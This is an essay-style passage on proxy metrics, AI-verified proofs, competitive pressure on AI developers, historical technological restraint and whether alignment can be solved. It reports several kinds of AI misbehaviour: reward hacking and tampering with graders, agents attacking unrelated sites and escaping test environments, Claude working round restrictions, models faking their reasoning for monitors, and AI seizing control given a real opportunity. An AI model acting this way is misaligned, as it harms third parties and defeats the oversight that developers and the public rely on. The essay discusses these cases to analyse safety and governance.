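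Where nobody can check the real goal, people measure something related to it. A researcher who can't wait ten years to count heart attacks might measure cholesterol after six weeks. Let V be the real quality of a solution and E the error in the measurement, so that the measured score is X = V + E. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average quality of solutions with a measured score of x is:

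x × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here var is variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, the real quality is on average half the measured score. A rough substitute can still be very useful, because picking the best of 1,000 solutions by this measure would give about 70 per cent of the improvement that a perfect measure would give.

The calculation assumes that E is random and unrelated to V, which can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with placebos in about 1,500 patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed. Results published in 1991 showed that 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of almost the same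 size, so the drugs had killed some patients even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

Reinforcement learning adds another danger because it searches for whatever raises the score. A model that learns to tamper with its tests can score well without writing a better program. Some people worried that AI would similarly exploit a bug in Lean's checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had seen no agent try this without being asked to. But AI was finding more bugs in proof checkers, so he built a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. Few substitutes in other fields could be protected this well.

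Developers can also ask one AI system to check another. If each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of errors, and they miss them independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If both miss the same errors, 10 per cent still get past, and the second check only makes people more confident. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, the economist Christian Catalini warns of this false confidence. He and his co-authors expect that AI will produce work faster than people can verify it, and that some companies will use it unverified.

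### What a proof nobody understands leaves out

Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. Lean checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms. For most of history people rarely had to distinguish explanation from correctness, because somebody had to understand a proof to check it.

Alpöge published no readable version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking. The true figure is about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge described the argument in outline, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that the description read "like it was written by an insane person" and that the only reason to take it seriously was the Lean code.

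Gowers fears that within a decade or two mathematics could have an enormous literature and no human community that truly understands it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks practical benefits could be lost too. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the clever new ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI.

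People can sometimes work out the explanation afterwards. Within weeks of OpenAI's result on unit distances, mathematicians had written a simpler version and substantially improved the bound. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. That proof was short enough for experts to read, whereas the Lean and Mathlib communities are still waiting for an explanation of the new ideas in the Riemann proof. AI may help write one, but no program can yet check whether an explanation has made anyone understand a proof.

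## Would unsolved safety problems stop developers?

Developers do not yet know how to make their most capable models reliably pursue the intended goals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay will last only until January if the company's safety work goes well.

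Unsolved safety problems have so far slowed developers but not stopped them. Looking at why developers keep going and how people have held back other technologies can help in judging whether this will continue.

### Why developers keep going

A company that stops training better models can expect to lose customers, and then investors and staff. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy, since it first sold shares to the public in November. Within weeks, the shares had dipped below the offer price.

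Countries compete too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Developers also argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because others would continue. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Every developer can reason this way, so they might all continue even if they would all prefer to stop.

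Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, tests this reasoning with some simple games. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, imagines two players who each decide whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, which is ten units. But there is a probability d that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose their ten units. Your average payoff is then:

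| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You pass | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20d | −1 − 10d |

If d is zero, this is an ordinary arms race, and building is better for you regardless of what the other player does. If d is one, building is suicide and you should never do it. At 50 per cent, you should copy the other player, because building alone gives you −1, which is worse than the 0 you get if neither builds, but if the other player builds, you get −6 by building and −10 by not building. You should always build if d is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the other player in between.

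Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. In this game, both players still race when the risk is that low. But the payoffs are made up, and extinction is much worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If each player loses 100 units from extinction instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only when d is below about 8 per cent.

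But if the other player is already building, a player still does better by joining in at any risk below 90 per cent, no matter how bad extinction is, because in the game the danger is fixed once anyone builds. Kaplan's argument is strongest if a second builder really adds no danger. In practice, a second developer can make the first one hurry, and a developer who works on safety instead can publish methods that protect everyone.

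Grace's more detailed model allows for this. In one example, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the opponent spends everything on capability, and half of your safety work also protects the opponent's system. You do best to spend everything on safety, even though this cuts your chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero. Other plausible numbers give the opposite answer, so the model does not prove that developers should stop, only that "others would continue" is not enough to justify continuing.

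Amodei also wants to stay in front to influence other companies' safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing to lead also makes everyone else race to build superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others' safety practices, though less.

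### Technologies that people held back

People have said before that nobody could stop a technology. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, WIRED magazine argued for years that human cloning was the future. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls the familiar reasoning that if the American government would not pay for the research, some "rogue lab" or perhaps China would do it anyway. Almost thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. Grace notes that countries have held back from cloning and genetically altering people without any explicit agreement to do so. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

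Strong incentives do not guarantee quick progress, even when nobody objects. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Alexander Fleming had noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at three cases with enormous potential benefits. One is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent about a thousand times that much damage. But climate scientists treated the subject as taboo for decades, and campaigners stopped even small experiments. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

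Nuclear power shows how limits on using a technology can slow its development. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by the same fraction. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

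The last case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the boards that approve medical research take the blame if a volunteer dies, and hardly anyone blames them for a delay.

Supersonic airliners failed mainly for commercial reasons. The American government stopped funding its own in 1971 and banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde, built by Britain and France, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 people, and only two airlines bought it. The restraint may not last, since President Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the American ban.

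| Technology | What held it back | Does AI share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Laws, disgust and little prospect of profit | Partly: many people fear AI, but it earns a lot of money |
| Geoengineering | A taboo among the scientists who would have studied it | Hardly: thousands of researchers already have careers in AI |
| Nuclear power | Accidents, protests and expensive safety rules | Partly: inspectors can find large data centres, but not easily tell what runs in them |
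| Challenge trials | Boards that take the blame for harm but not for delay | Not yet: no such board has to approve a training run |
| Supersonic airliners | Noise, high costs and few customers | Hardly: AI has more than a billion users |

In all three of AI Impacts' cases, strong social norms kept companies and governments away from something valuable, especially where regulators enforced them, and AI Impacts expects this lesson to apply to AI. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose its reputation as well as pay a fine. If people came to see unsafe AI training the same way, few companies would dare to do it.

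AI Impacts admits that the comparison has a serious weakness. Society would have gained from more nuclear plants or faster vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that gain any one company could have kept. An AI company can sell access to its model as soon as it is ready. The temptation to build AI is therefore probably stronger than in those cases, even if the total benefit is similar.

The cases also come from a search for examples of restraint, so they show that restraint is possible but not how common it is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but describes them as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

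AI may also need much stricter restraint than nuclear power. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a country that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, preventing most such systems would not be enough. If 20 developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

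Some people think a lasting ban would require a global police state, because research would move to countries with weaker rules, and because better algorithms would eventually let someone build AGI on a home computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that such fears have not come true for other technologies. But few of those technologies became cheaper as fast as computing has. If the cost of training a given model fell threefold every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $17,000 in ten years. A ban that depended on monitoring large data centres would work for a while and then get steadily harder to enforce.

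This counts against the claim that developers will carry on whatever happens. It doesn't refute the posed-task argument or Bostrom's conjecture, since both assume that work continues.

### What companies did in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that has no such unconditional commitment.

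Anthropic (2026) said part of the problem was that it was hard to tell when a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company may be unable to achieve some protections alone, such as security good enough to stop the most capable government hackers from stealing a model.

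The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. It doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when keeping a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

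By September, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). At the end of the month, six companies signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the government was considering making it binding.

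In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but still gave up a useful way of testing its models, though it continued to train them.

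Anthropic went further when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. The company will wait longer if its safety and security are not good enough by then. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This is good evidence that a leading company will give up some of its lead for safety even when no law requires it.

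Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. If a company finished a new model every 120 days and used each one to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

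OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But a company can delay releases while continuing development. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies have debated keeping the best future models only for internal use. Such models could still speed up AI research, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

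### Could a court or a government stop them?

If no company will stop alone, somebody else could make them all stop. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued five companies under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

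An order against all five would partly answer Kaplan's objection, because the main American competitors would have to stop at the same time, but it would not bind companies in China. The lawsuit may also make executives more careful about what they say, since the most candid warnings are now evidence against their companies.

The European Union already has some of the power that the non-profits want a court to use. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that agents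 had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Losing the European market would be expensive, but a company could keep training models in the United States and selling them elsewhere. Some lawyers argue that the European law exempts research, which might leave the Commission unable to regulate the testing of unreleased models. Limits on deployment slowed the development of nuclear power, but AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, since developers can improve a model a great deal before they sell it.

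### Is alignment a posed task?

If people eventually solve any possible task that they keep working on, they should eventually solve alignment too. But the premises of this posed-task argument are harder to defend for alignment than for AGI. The human brain shows that intelligence is possible, whereas nobody has seen people reliably control something much more intelligent than themselves. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to babies as a precedent, because they get their mothers to look after them. But evolution gave mothers that instinct, and developers would have to find their own way to produce something similar in AI.

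Success in safety is also harder to recognise. A model might behave well because it has the intended goals, or because it has detected that researchers are testing it. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

Two studies from August 2026 show that progress on a safety problem depends heavily on whether researchers can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Wei's verifier's law would predict this result, because a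 test gave each failure a score that the agents could try to lower.

The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether models could judge which alignment research was worth doing. Given 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts about which proposal in a pair was better 60 per cent of the time. The estimate for human judges was 77 per cent, so people often disagree too.

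Even 60 per cent may overstate the models' judgement. It is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and coin tosses would match the experts on 55 or more about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried more than one model, which makes a lucky top score more likely. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). These results show little sign that models' judgement about safety research improves as they get better at mathematics.

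AI can therefore already help fix known, measurable failures, at least in small models. People still have to notice which failures matter and invent the tests for them. That is a problem because developers need to solve alignment before they build systems that could cause irreparable harm.

### If the first serious failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people cannot solve alignment by ordinary trial and error. When a steam boiler explodes, engineers can study the wreckage and build a better one. But if an AI system powerful enough to overpower humanity had the wrong goals, nobody would be able to try again, so people would have to succeed the first time they built such a system.

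A small change to the posed-task argument shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and fails irreversibly with probability f. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and people try again. The chance of eventual success is:

s + (1 − s − f)s + (1 − s − f)²s + … = s/(s + f)

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and no failure is irreversible, developers who keep trying are certain to succeed eventually. If each attempt also has a 2 per cent chance of irreversible failure, the chance of eventual success falls to 83 per cent, and if that risk is 10 per cent, it falls to one half. Developers can't raise these figures by persisting, only by making success more likely or irreversible failure less likely on each attempt.

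Amodei replies that developers can practise on weaker systems. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack in any significant way. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

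The attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it showed developers a kind of failure that Amodei thinks could have been catastrophic in a more capable swarm. Researchers can also create failures on purpose. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

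This kind of practice lowers f if powerful systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. Yudkowsky worries that they will not. A weak system with the wrong goals may have nothing to gain from rebelling, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods will then stop working. Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

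Researchers can give a model a fake opportunity to take control and see whether it takes it. This test works only if the model can't tell that the opportunity is fake, and more capable models are harder to fool. Practice on weaker systems should prevent many failures, but it can't rule out the one Yudkowsky fears most, in which a model takes control when it has a real opportunity.

Alignment work also takes time. Amodei thinks that slowing down by even a year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is roughly nine to seventeen times as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November.
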